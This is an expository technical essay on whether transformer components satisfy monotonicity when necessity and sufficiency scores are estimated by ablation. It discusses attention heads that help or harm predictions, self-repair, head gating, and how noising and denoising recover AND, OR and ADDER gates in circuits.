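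Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise with a model of decision-making that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. In this model, each option has a fixed value plus independent noise from a common distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If there are more than two options and the choices follow a language model's softmax probabilities, the noise must be Gumbel. The argument therefore depends on Thurstone's model, and they describe their use of it as an appeal to precedent. They also note that other mechanisms satisfy counterfactual stability.

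Using the sampler's actual code to settle the matter would make PN partly a measure of the sampler. A computer's random numbers come from a deterministic program, so the code determines what the sampler would have output from the same starting state. But that output depends on details such as the order of the tokens in the vocabulary, so replacing one correct sampler with another would change PN even if every weight and token probability stayed the same.

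Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that a sampling model is meant to be random, and that to learn what it might have answered to another prompt, one should run it on that prompt. On this view, the original output carries no information about the counterfactual one, and counterfactual stability is an added bias towards similar outputs. That bias suits some purposes, he says, but hinders the search for small changes to a prompt that lead to very different answers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) fits this description well, since it generates alternative versions of student writing and treats recovered noise as an adjustable control for similarity to a reference text.

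Beckers leaves changes to the model's parameters for later work. Extending his rule to components means drawing the noise independently in the two runs, which can give a positive PN to a component that has no effect on the output. If a component is disconnected from the output and the prompt succeeds half the time, independent draws give the component a PN of 0.5, because half of the successes would turn into failures on a fresh draw. Sharing the noise between the runs gives it a PN of zero. Sharing therefore seems the better convention for judging what a component contributes, but this is not evidence that components are monotonic.

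Haugh and Singal treat monotonicity and stability as optional constraints to add when knowledge of the subject supports them. Chatzi and colleagues report that Haugh and Singal also criticize stability because it can permit some of the counterfactuals it was meant to exclude. Leaving out such assumptions usually reduces precision. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), on models of sequential decisions, says that bounds without assumptions about the mechanism are often very wide and sometimes run from 0 to 1. Per-prompt bounds for a transformer can be much narrower when the success probabilities are known and close to 0 or 1. Even for prompts A and B, whose outcomes are far from certain, the harmed share is at least 0.15 under every coupling.

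## Whether transformer components satisfy monotonicity

The same component can satisfy monotonicity on one set of prompts and violate it on another. A transformer's design allows a component to harm some prompts, and on varied text most of the influential components probably harm at least a few. It is harder to say how many prompts they harm, because the main studies measured logits, losses and averages instead of counting the wrong answers that a component causes.

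### Why the architecture gives no guarantee

The transformer architecture does not guarantee monotonicity, as it would if each component could only raise the correct answer's score relative to other answers' scores. Each component writes a vector computed from the text so far, without access to the correct answer. That vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others, whether or not they are correct.

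The weights that produce this vector can have either sign. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) describes each attention head by two matrices. One determines which positions the head attends to, and the other determines what it writes to the residual stream when it attends there. Two heads can therefore attend to the same name while one raises its logit and the other lowers it, and GPT-2 small contains heads of both kinds.

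A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. In the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues found four heads that make later heads attend less to the repeated name, John, and so more to Mary. This helps because the repeated name is always the wrong answer in IOI. In a passage that should continue with the repeated name, the same four heads would presumably draw attention away from the correct answer.

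Normalisation links components that otherwise have nothing to do with each other. Before converting the residual stream into logits, a transformer divides it by a factor S proportional to its length, in a step called LayerNorm (or RMSNorm, a close variant). Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so S falls and everything the other components wrote counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect on a single token's logit. If no later head or MLP layer responds to the ablation, and the replacement value adds almost nothing to the token's logit, their result simplifies to

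new logit = (S / S′) × (old logit − direct effect),

where S′ is the factor after the ablation and the direct effect is what the head itself had added to that token's logit.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15.0 and its closest rival has 14.9. The head contributes 0.2 to the correct token and nothing to the rival, and S / S′ is 1.02. After the ablation, the correct token's logit is 1.02 × 14.8 ≈ 15.10 and the rival's is 1.02 × 14.9 ≈ 15.20. The correct token's logit rises, which on its own would suggest that the head was harmful, but the model now gives the wrong answer, so this is a helped prompt.

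The final normalisation multiplies every logit by the same factor, apart from a fixed bias, so by itself it can't change which token has the highest logit. It can still create harmed prompts if success requires a logit difference above a nonzero threshold. Normalisation also occurs before each earlier layer, and the heads and MLP layers that receive the rescaled vector may respond in either direction.

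Rushing and Nanda measured the final normalisation factor for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The factor fell on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. No other component comes after that layer, so normalisation must have caused the rise.

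Many recent models also use gated MLP layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream. One number, the gate, is mostly positive, while the other can have either sign. A head that increases the gate raises the unit's output when the other number is positive and lowers it when that number is negative. The direction of the head's effect therefore depends on what other components have written to the residual stream.

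### A head that boosts the last name mentioned

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of whichever name appears last in the prompt. Each prompt has two candidate names, and the model succeeds if the correct one has the higher logit. Let m be the correct name's logit minus the other name's without the head.

If the last name mentioned is correct, the head raises the lead from m to m + 2, so it helps when m is between −2 and 0. If the last name is wrong, the head lowers the lead to m − 2, so it harms when m is between 0 and 2. At any other value of m, one name is too far ahead for the head to change which name leads. The following counts are for 100 invented prompts.

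| Last name mentioned | Helped | Harmed | Always right | Always wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 0 | 36 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| All prompts | 18 | 10 | 56 | 16 | 100 |

The success rate is 0.74 with the head and 0.66 without it, so the head looks mildly useful. Its PN is 18/74, or 0.24, but the monotonicity formula gives 8/74, or 0.11, because the head also causes failure on 10% of prompts. The head follows one simple rule on every prompt, so these failures do not come from noise or a fault in the ablation.

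Monotonicity does hold for the 60 prompts in the first row. In the second row it holds in reverse, because removing the head never turns a success into a failure. A researcher who knew the head's rule could sort the prompts beforehand and apply the formulas to each row separately.

People who build datasets from templates often do this sorting by accident. In IOI, the last name mentioned is always the repeated one, which is the wrong answer, so this head would lower the correct name's lead by 2 on every prompt. On a dataset where the last name is always the right answer, it would raise the lead by 2 on every prompt. If we tested the head on only one of these datasets, its effect would seem to have a fixed direction.

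Reports that a component is "harmful" can therefore describe quite different situations:

- The component harms some prompts and helps none. Monotonicity fails as defined, but it holds once "absent" and "present" trade places, and the formulas then apply to the removal of the component. With p1 = 0.70 and p0 = 0.85, for example, removal corrects 0.15/0.30, or half, of the intact model's failures.
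- The component helps some prompts and harms others, like the invented head. Swapping the labels merely exchanges the helped and harmed prompts, so monotonicity fails in both directions.
- The component helps against one background and harms against another. It may be monotonic in each direction separately, provided that one states the background.

The averages don't show which situation applies. The rates 0.70 and 0.85 also fit 5 helped prompts and 20 harmed ones per hundred.

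### Heads that write against the right answer

Wang and colleagues found the best-known examples of heads with a negative effect. They used path patching to look for heads in GPT-2 small that act directly on the logits in IOI. For each head, they ran an IOI prompt but replaced what the head sends towards the logits with what it sends on a matching prompt with three unrelated names. The replacement did not reach other attention heads, so the measured change excludes any response from them.

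Replacing the output of three heads caused a large fall in the average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. These "name mover" heads attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Replacing the output of either of two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the layer number comes first), caused a large rise. Wang and colleagues called these two heads "negative name movers" because they also attend to names but lower the logits of those names.

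A test of the weights suggests that name movers and negative heads each act consistently across almost all names. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for each name mover. When they reversed the sign of the output, the figure was 98% for the negative heads and 12% for an average head.

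On IOI, then, the two negative heads seem to act in a consistent direction, but they can cause very few errors. Over 100,000 prompts, the intact model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, so by this measure no component can cause failures on more than 0.7% of prompts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) add in *Copy Suppression* that the negative heads lower the correct name's logit on this task, but not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

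A larger share of prompts could be harmed when the prompts are harder. Wang and colleagues built harder prompts by adding a middle sentence about Mary before the one in which John hands something over, so that both names occur twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, so up to that share could be harmed by one component or another. The error rate was only 0.4% in a control set of equal length, where the middle sentence repeated John instead of Mary, so the extra sentence alone does not explain the errors.

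McDougall and colleagues then studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. The head lowers the model's average loss on this text, where loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the actual next token. The head does this through what they call copy suppression. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit.

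In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a second "love". Head 10.7 pushes "love" down, which makes "war" more likely. In IOI, the earlier layers predict a copy of "Mary", which is the correct answer, so the head makes the correct answer less likely when it pushes the copy down.

McDougall and colleagues have good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main function. They sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head mattered most, which account for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a word from the text, the head attended strongly to that word, and the word was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. When they removed everything from the head except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, measured by how far the next-token probabilities moved.

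Head 10.7 is a real counterpart to the invented head, since it follows a fixed rule that helps or hurts depending on whether copying is right. The sign of its effect on the correct token almost certainly varies within ordinary text, because some repeated words are correct continuations and others aren't. But the sampled web predictions came from cases where the head reduced the loss, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often the head increases it.

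A lower loss also need not mean more correct answers. The intact GPT-2 small is somewhat overconfident, and removing the direct effect of head 10.7 makes it underconfident overall. A head that lowers a model's confidence in its wrong answers can reduce the loss substantially without changing any top token. The prompts with those wrong answers would all count as always wrong, because the model gets them wrong with or without the head.

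### When later layers compensate for an ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference on IOI fell by only 5%, though they had expected performance to collapse. Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest direct influence after the ablation and called them "backup name movers". *The Hydra Effect*, by McGrath and colleagues, studied similar compensation after whole layers were removed. According to Rushing and Nanda, it used a dataset of factual statements and found no clear correlation between a layer's direct effect and the result of ablating it.

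Compensation by itself doesn't violate monotonicity. Say that a head directly adds a positive amount d to the correct answer's lead, and that later layers restore a fraction r of d when a researcher ablates the head. The head's net effect on the lead is

d × (1 − r).

If r is between 0 and 1 on every prompt, the head's net effect is never negative, but the head helps on fewer prompts, which lowers PNS and PN. If r exceeds 1, the later layers have overcorrected, and the model does better without the head.

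| Lead with the head | Direct contribution (d) | Fraction restored (r) | Lead without the head | Kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 0 | −2.0 | Helped |
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Always right |
| −0.2 | 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | Always wrong |
| −0.2 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | Harmed |

Overcorrection makes a prompt harmed only if the intact model is wrong by a small enough margin for the extra restoration to overcome. If the lead in the last row were −1.0 instead of −0.2, ablating the head would raise it only to −0.7, and the prompt would count as always wrong.

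Copy suppression is one way monotonicity could fail. When a name mover copies "Mary", the negative heads lower the logit of "Mary". If a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less, and part of its lost lead returns. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in IOI to the two negative heads. If a head's copying ever caused the negative heads to lower a word's logit by more than the head itself raised it, removing that head would raise the logit.

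Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text rather than in a single task. They resample-ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data, and recorded the change in the correct next token's logit. They define self-repair as this change minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3.

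For many heads, later components repaired only part of the loss on average. These averages are compatible with monotonicity, but the results for single tokens are less so. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M and found that the amount of repair varied widely for the same head. Sometimes it was far larger than the head's direct effect, so the correct token's logit went up when they removed the head. For two of the four heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the result of ablation.

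Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to showing violations of monotonicity on single prompts, because it compares the same token with and without the head. Three features of the experiment make it hard to turn the plots into a harmed share:

- Rushing and Nanda chose the four heads by hand, so they may not be typical.
- The replacement values in resample ablation will occasionally favour the correct token by luck.
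- They measured the correct token's logit and not its lead over other tokens. As in the example with logits of 15.0 and 14.9, the logit can rise while the model loses the right answer.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that the final normalisation could account for around 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. That portion comes from a factor common to all tokens, so it does not affect which token ranks first. Some of the apparent overcorrection probably disappears when one compares the correct token with its rivals.

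Ablating a head can instead make later components perform worse, so that the logit falls by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" but do not study it. The breakage raises PN, and it does not violate monotonicity if the head's direct effect is positive.

### Heads whose role depends on other heads

The backup name movers also suggest that whether a head helps or hurts the correct answer can depend on which other heads are active. Wang and colleagues examined what the eight backup heads did before the name movers were ablated. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and two mainly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Yet those last two were among the heads that contributed most to the correct answer after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads did not have large negative effects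 in the intact model, so any change of sign was from slightly negative to clearly positive.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) examined this dependence across whole models. The method multiplies each attention head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts all the gates together to maximize the probability of the correct text in a dataset.

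A gate can end up near 1 either because the head is useful or because it makes no difference. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues start from one fitted set of gates and continue in two directions. One continuation adds slight pressure to open every gate, and the other adds slight pressure to close every gate. They then classify the heads as follows:

- A facilitating head keeps its gate open despite the pressure to close it.
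- An interfering head keeps its gate closed despite the pressure to open it.
- An irrelevant head goes whichever way the pressure pushes it.

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters, using datasets for syntax, common sense and mathematics. They repeated the fit with ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. As a check, they switched single heads on and off within the fitted configurations. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable and removing interfering heads made it more probable, consistent with their labels.

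The labels varied greatly from seed to seed. On the syntax task in the 1B model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one seed and 57.2% were interfering in at least one. These add up to 129.3%, so at least 29.3% of heads must have been both. The same argument gives the lower bound for PNS. The table shows this minimum overlap for every model and task, calculated from the published percentages.

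| Model | Syntax | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29.3% | 0% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.2% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28.9% | 23.9% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7% | 0% | 0% |

These are minimum shares, so there may be overlap even where the entry is 0%. In the 8B model on mathematics, for example, 21.2% of heads interfered in at least one seed, and all of them could also have facilitated in another.

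Heads that interfered in all ten seeds made up at most 1.3% of heads on mathematics (in the 3B model) and at most 0.2% on syntax. By this method, very few heads are always harmful, whichever other heads are active. Heads that consistently facilitated were also uncommon on syntax, at 0.7% to 1.5%, but made up 18.3% to 38.3% of heads on mathematics.

Redundancy explains part of the variation. If two groups of heads can each do a task, one seed may keep the first group and another the second, so a head can be facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in the next. Redundancy alone doesn't explain why a head would become interfering. Either the head's output must help when combined with some heads and hurt when combined with others, or the fitting process must have closed some gates arbitrarily. Counting a head if it passes the threshold in any of ten seeds makes such accidents more likely to be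 included, and more seeds would raise the percentages further.

The seeds differ in which gates the fit opened or closed, and each label summarises a head's role across a whole dataset. The overlaps therefore show that a head's average role depends on the configuration of the other heads, but not that the head helps some prompts and harms others in the intact model. A head could facilitate in one configuration and interfere in another without harming any prompt when all the other heads run normally.

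Gates also range only from 0 to 1, so the study provides no evidence about steering, in which researchers amplify a component or feature beyond its natural strength.

### How much a component's effect varies between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured variation between prompts directly. For each edge in GPT-2 small (a connection along which one component's output reaches another), they replaced the value passing along it with its value on a corrupted prompt and recorded the change in the model's output. They computed these changes exactly, by rerunning the model, for IOI and for Greater-Than, a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt.

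An edge's effect varied considerably from one prompt to the next, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. This variation is compatible with monotonicity, because an effect can vary between, for example, 1 and 3 logits without changing sign. Méloux and colleagues do not count how often the sign changes, but the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean limits how often it can. If the standard deviation is half the mean, Cantelli's inequality implies that at most a fifth of prompts can have an effect that is zero or opposite in sign to the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the effects were normally distributed, about 2.3% would have the opposite sign.

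Results differ with edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates each effect from gradients instead of rerunning the model. With this method, the standard deviation of an effect often exceeded its mean. This would allow many more sign changes, but some would be estimation errors. Exact runs are therefore better for finding harmed prompts.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) report a score that changes sign, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence about monotonicity. They compared two interventions on each attention layer and MLP layer in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 500 pairs of prompts per task. One replaces the layer's output at the last position with its output on another prompt, and the other replaces it with zero. For each intervention, they averaged the squared change in the correct answer's lead over a chosen wrong answer. The score is the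 first average minus the second, after scaling both by the natural variation in the lead.

For the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the score is positive on factual recall (0.103) and negative on IOI. On factual recall, replacing the layer's output with its output from another prompt disrupts the model more than setting it to zero, while on IOI zeroing is more disruptive. For the factual recall prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", substituting the layer's output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to 95th.

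Squaring removes the direction of each change, so a layer that raises the lead by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half gets the same average as one that raises it by 2 on all of them. The score therefore cannot distinguish a layer that may violate monotonicity from one that does not. Guo and colleagues do show that the first MLP layer's importance depends on both the task and the replacement value.

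### From changes in logits to harmed prompts

Some of the results above can be used to roughly estimate the harmed share, though none measures it directly. This is possible because a small change in the correct answer's lead can change whether the model answers correctly only on prompts where the lead is already close to zero.

Let e be the amount that a component adds to the lead on a particular prompt. A positive e helps if the lead without the component is between −e and 0. A negative e harms if the lead without the component is between 0 and the size of e. When the effects are small compared with the spread of leads, and unrelated to them, the chance of falling in either interval is roughly proportional to its width. It follows that

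harmed / helped ≈ (average size of the negative effects) / (average size of the positive effects),

where both averages run over all prompts and count effects of the other sign as zero.

If the effects also follow a normal distribution with a positive mean, this ratio depends only on their standard deviation divided by their mean.

| Standard deviation ÷ mean | Prompts with a negative effect | Harmed per 100 helped | Monotonicity formula as a share of the true PN |
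|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.4 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 7.7 | 92% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 28 | 72% |

At the ratio that Méloux and colleagues often found, monotonicity would be false but the formula would be almost exact. Harmed prompts are much rarer than prompts with a negative effect, because the negative effects are mostly small and few leads are close enough to zero for such effects to reverse them. At a ratio of 2, the formula would underestimate PN by more than a quarter.

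The calculation is only a guide. Rushing and Nanda found that a head tends to have a substantial direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens, so a normal distribution describes its effects on general text poorly. Copy suppression also acts where earlier layers already favour a token, so its effects are probably related to the lead. The ratio from Méloux and colleagues describes edges on two narrow tasks, where the templates may have fixed the direction.

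Paired counts would avoid these problems and take little new work to collect. Rushing and Nanda's experiment already runs Pythia-1B with and without each head on a million tokens. Recording whether the top token was correct in each run would fill in the table of helped and harmed prompts for every head. A test for harmed prompts also needs tokens that the model gets wrong, and a small model gets many tokens wrong in ordinary text.

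## Necessity and sufficiency scores for circuits

A component's contribution to a circuit depends on which of the other components are running. This matters when a researcher noises a component to show that it is necessary and denoises it to show that it is sufficient, because the other components are in different states in the two experiments.

### Noising and denoising test different causes

Noising and denoising both use a clean prompt that the model answers correctly and a corrupted prompt on which it gives some other answer. Let Y(a, b) be 1 if the model gives the clean prompt's answer and 0 if it doesn't. Here a is the state of one component, b is the state of the rest of the network, and each is 1 for clean or 0 for corrupted. Noising compares Y(1, 1) with Y(0, 1), and denoising compares Y(0, 0) with Y(1, 0), so the two comparisons have no run in common.

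Tian and Pearl proved an identity that links the three scores of a single cause:

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x′, y′) × PS.

With paired runs, the relation simplifies to p1 × PN = PNS = (1 − p0) × PS, because the same helped prompts then count toward both PN and PS.

Suppose a researcher has 100 prompt pairs. The model gives the clean answer on every clean prompt and on no corrupted prompt. Noising one head breaks the answer on 70 pairs, and denoising it restores the answer on 20.

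| Background | p1 | p0 | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (noising) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Corrupted (denoising) | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The identity holds within each row. But a researcher who reports the noising result as the head's necessity and the denoising result as its sufficiency takes 0.70 from the first row and 0.20 from the second. Applying the identity to this pair would imply that 0.70 equals 0.20. Both figures are correct, but 0.70 is the PN of one cause and 0.20 is the PS of another.

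### AND, OR and exclusive-or

The difference between the two rows is evidence about how the head combines with the rest of the network. For example, suppose the background is a single component, B. The table gives the outcome under three possible rules, where exclusive-or means the model succeeds if exactly one of the two components is present.

| A | B | A and B | A or B | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
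| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding A to each background then gives these kinds of prompt.

| Background | A and B | A or B | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| B present | Helped | Always right | Harmed |
| B absent | Always wrong | Helped | Helped |

Under the AND rule, A is necessary when B is present but not sufficient when B is absent. Under the OR rule, A is sufficient when B is absent but not necessary when B is present. Neither rule produces a harmed prompt, but exclusive-or does, because A helps when B is absent and harms when B is present. The intact model has both components and fails on such prompts, so a researcher who keeps only the prompts that model gets right excludes these cases.

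For the head with scores of 0.70 and 0.20, at least 50 of the 100 pairs must follow the AND pattern, because noising breaks them and denoising doesn't restore them.

### Sorting the edges of GPT-2 small

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), use this difference to sort the edges of a circuit. They consider several sender components that feed one receiver, and define three "gates" by what happens to the receiver's effect on the output:

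- In an AND gate, ablating any one sender nearly removes the effect.
- In an OR gate, the effect survives until every sender is ablated.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately, so each ablation reduces the effect further.

Noising starts with every sender present, so removing one changes the output at AND and ADDER gates. Denoising starts with every sender absent, so adding one changes the output at OR and ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues therefore find one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the denoising circuit missed, and the rule will label them AND.

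They tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same receiver and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. For AND edges, removing two changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. For OR edges, removing one had little effect. For ADDER edges, removing a second added substantially to the change. The single-edge OR result is close to guaranteed, because an edge gets that label only if it appeared unimportant under noising. The two-edge results are better evidence, since the labelling rule doesn't determine them.

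The gates a search recovers also depend on the search method. Chen and colleagues compare three methods. ACDC is a greedy search that tests edges one at a time and discards those that don't matter. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. Edge Pruning optimises a mask that determines which edges to keep.

| Search method | Intervention | AND edges | OR edges | ADDER edges |
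|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy or mask | Noising | All | Some | All |
| Gradient estimate | Noising | All | None | All |
| Greedy or mask | Denoising | Some | All | All |
| Gradient estimate | Denoising | None | All | All |

With two OR edges, greedy noising discards the first one it tests, because the second still carries the signal. It then has to keep the second, which is the only one left. The mask method also generally keeps one of the two, and the mask's starting values influence which one. A gradient estimate scores each edge while both are present, so it rates both as unimportant.

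This also explains why a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without accounting for all of it. Chen and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task in isolation, and complete if removing it from the model destroys performance. The smallest faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one from each OR gate, while the smallest complete circuit contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one from each AND gate.

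In the experiments on IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task, circuits found by combining noising and denoising were about as faithful as circuits of the same size found by noising alone. Removing the circuits found by combining the two did more damage, so they were more complete. They also varied less between random seeds. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two circuits differed fell by about 22 for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning.

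When Chen and colleagues matched the gates to the published IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always joined senders with the same function, such as a head and its backups, while the AND gates typically joined senders with different functions. It remains unclear how common each gate is, because the greedy search found nearly equal numbers of the three but the mask method found many more ADDER edges.

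### Where inhibition goes

All three gates are monotone, since adding a sender never reduces the receiver's effect. None of them represents inhibition, in which one component blocks or reverses what another does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates, such as exclusive-or, may exist, but argue that their three labels cover every edge in the two circuits. They do, but only because every edge must be in the first circuit, the second or both, so the labels don't show that the edges behave monotonically.

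An inhibitory edge can still enter the circuit because the method measures the distance between two output distributions. This distance is never negative, so an edge counts as important whether removing it damages or improves the answer. The labels can then be misleading. Suppose a receiver is active if A is present and an inhibitor N is absent. When both are present, removing N activates the receiver, while removing A changes nothing. When both are absent, adding A activates the receiver, while adding N changes nothing. The rule would label N's edge AND and A's edge OR, although both belong to the same gate and neither label describes it.

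Exclusive-or edges would be mislabeled as ADDER, because changing one sender affects the output from either starting point. Removing both senders would reveal the error, because the second removal cancels the effect of the first at an exclusive-or gate but adds to it at an ADDER gate.

### Monotonicity for sets of components

For a circuit, monotonicity has to cover sets of components. A prompt is monotone over a group of components if, whenever the model succeeds with some of them present, it also succeeds when any others from the group are added. Equivalently, adding any one component never turns success into failure, whichever of the others are present.

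That is far more than single ablations can test. With ten components, there are 5,120 ways to add one component to a set of the others. Noising each component in turn tests ten of these, and denoising each tests another ten.

The untested cases can matter. Suppose that the model succeeds on a prompt if

(A and not N) or B.

Here A might be a head that copies the right name, N a head that suppresses copied names, and B a separate route to the answer.

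| Components present | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Failure |
| A | Success |
| N | Failure |
| B | Success |
| A, N | Failure |
| A, B | Success |
| N, B | Success |
| A, N, B | Success |

A alone succeeds, A with N fails, and all three together succeed. The prompt is therefore not monotone over the group, because adding N to A turns a success into a failure. Removing one component from the full group, or adding one to the empty group, doesn't reveal this. When all three are present, only removing B causes a failure. When none are present, adding A or B produces the answer and adding N does nothing. All three components look harmless in both experiments because N causes a failure only when A is present and B is absent, and neither experiment adds or removes N under those conditions.

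B's necessity also depends on N. When A, B and N are all present, removing B causes failure. If N is removed first, A can produce the answer without B. B's necessity score therefore partly measures N's effect on A, even though N's own score is zero.

### Greedy pruning and claims of minimality

Greedy pruning starts with every component and tries removing each in turn, leaving it out if the model still succeeds. For the prompt above, five of the six possible orders leave only B, and the order N, B, A leaves only A. Either component is sufficient on its own, but the circuit containing only A misdescribes the intact model, where N blocks A and the model succeeds because of B.

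An OR gate also makes pruning depend on order, so order dependence can occur without inhibition. If the prompt is monotone and a circuit fails whenever a single component is removed, then no smaller circuit inside it is sufficient. If a smaller sufficient circuit did exist, we could remove a component outside it from the larger circuit. The remaining circuit would still contain the smaller one, so by monotonicity it would succeed, which contradicts the assumption that every such removal causes failure.

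Without monotonicity this guarantee fails, even if every component only adds fixed amounts to the answers' scores. Suppose A adds 1 to the correct answer's score, and two wrong answers start at zero. Component N adds 2 to the first wrong answer and subtracts 2 from the second. Component R does the opposite.

| Components present | Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Result |
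|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, R | 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |
| A, N | 1 | 2 | −2 | Failure |
| A, R | 1 | −2 | 2 | Failure |
| N, R | 0 | 0 | 0 | Failure (tie) |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | Success |

Removing any one of the three components makes the answer wrong, so greedy pruning stops immediately and returns all three as a minimal circuit. But A is sufficient by itself, and N and R are each necessary only because the other is present.

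A claim that a circuit is minimal can therefore mean that no single component is removable, or that no smaller circuit inside it works. Removing components one at a time supports only the first, weaker claim unless there are separate grounds for assuming monotonicity. Removing pairs as well would catch this example, but it is only a partial remedy.

### Circuits that do better than the whole model

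When a circuit gives the right answer a higher probability than the full model does, that is a direct sign of inhibition. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, found this on half of their test prompts. They trained a small five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active at each token, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret.

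For a given prompt they added neurons to a circuit by beam search, which explores several promising circuits at once, and measured two ratios:

- Faithfulness (F) is the probability of the target word with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, divided by its probability in the intact model.
- Completeness (C) is its probability with the circuit's own neurons set to zero, divided by the same quantity. A low C means that removing the circuit does a lot of damage.

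Across 16 prompts, 15 circuits reached an F of 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12 neurons. At a fixed size of 20 neurons, the average F was 1.01 and the median C was 0.12. F exceeded 1 on eight prompts. The table shows five of the 16 prompts, including the one with the highest F.

| Target word | Probability in intact model | Neurons for F ≥ 0.95 | Neurons for C ≤ 0.2 | F at 20 neurons | C at 20 neurons |
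|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chase | 81.5% | 13 | 39 | 1.112 | 0.338 |
| voice | 94.8% | 5 | 6 | 1.054 | 0.057 |
| cry | 83.8% | 15 | 3 | 1.041 | 0.006 |
| mirror | 99.9% | 3 | Over 50 | 1.000 | 0.625 |
| paper | 97.7% | Over 50 | 18 | 0.939 | 0.166 |

For "chase", the 20-neuron circuit raises the probability from 81.5% to about 91%. Korznikov and colleagues explain that F can exceed 1 when the neurons left out are "net-suppressive", meaning that together they lower the probability of the target word, though some may still raise it individually. An F below 1 doesn't rule out suppressive neurons outside the circuit, since helpful ones there may outweigh them.

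F also has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed 100%. The intact model already predicts "mirror" with 99.9% probability, so F can't go above 1.001 for that prompt. For "voice" the ceiling is about 1.055, and the circuit's F almost reaches it. F can therefore rise far above 1 only on the prompts with the lowest starting probabilities. Of the five prompts with a starting probability below 90%, four had an F above 1.04.

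These results violate monotonicity over sets if the outcome is the probability of the target word. They contain no harmed prompts if success means predicting the right word, because the intact model gave all 16 targets a probability of at least 80% and so was right on every prompt. The search also ranked neurons by their effect on the target's probability, which probably favoured helpful neurons and left suppressive ones outside the circuit.

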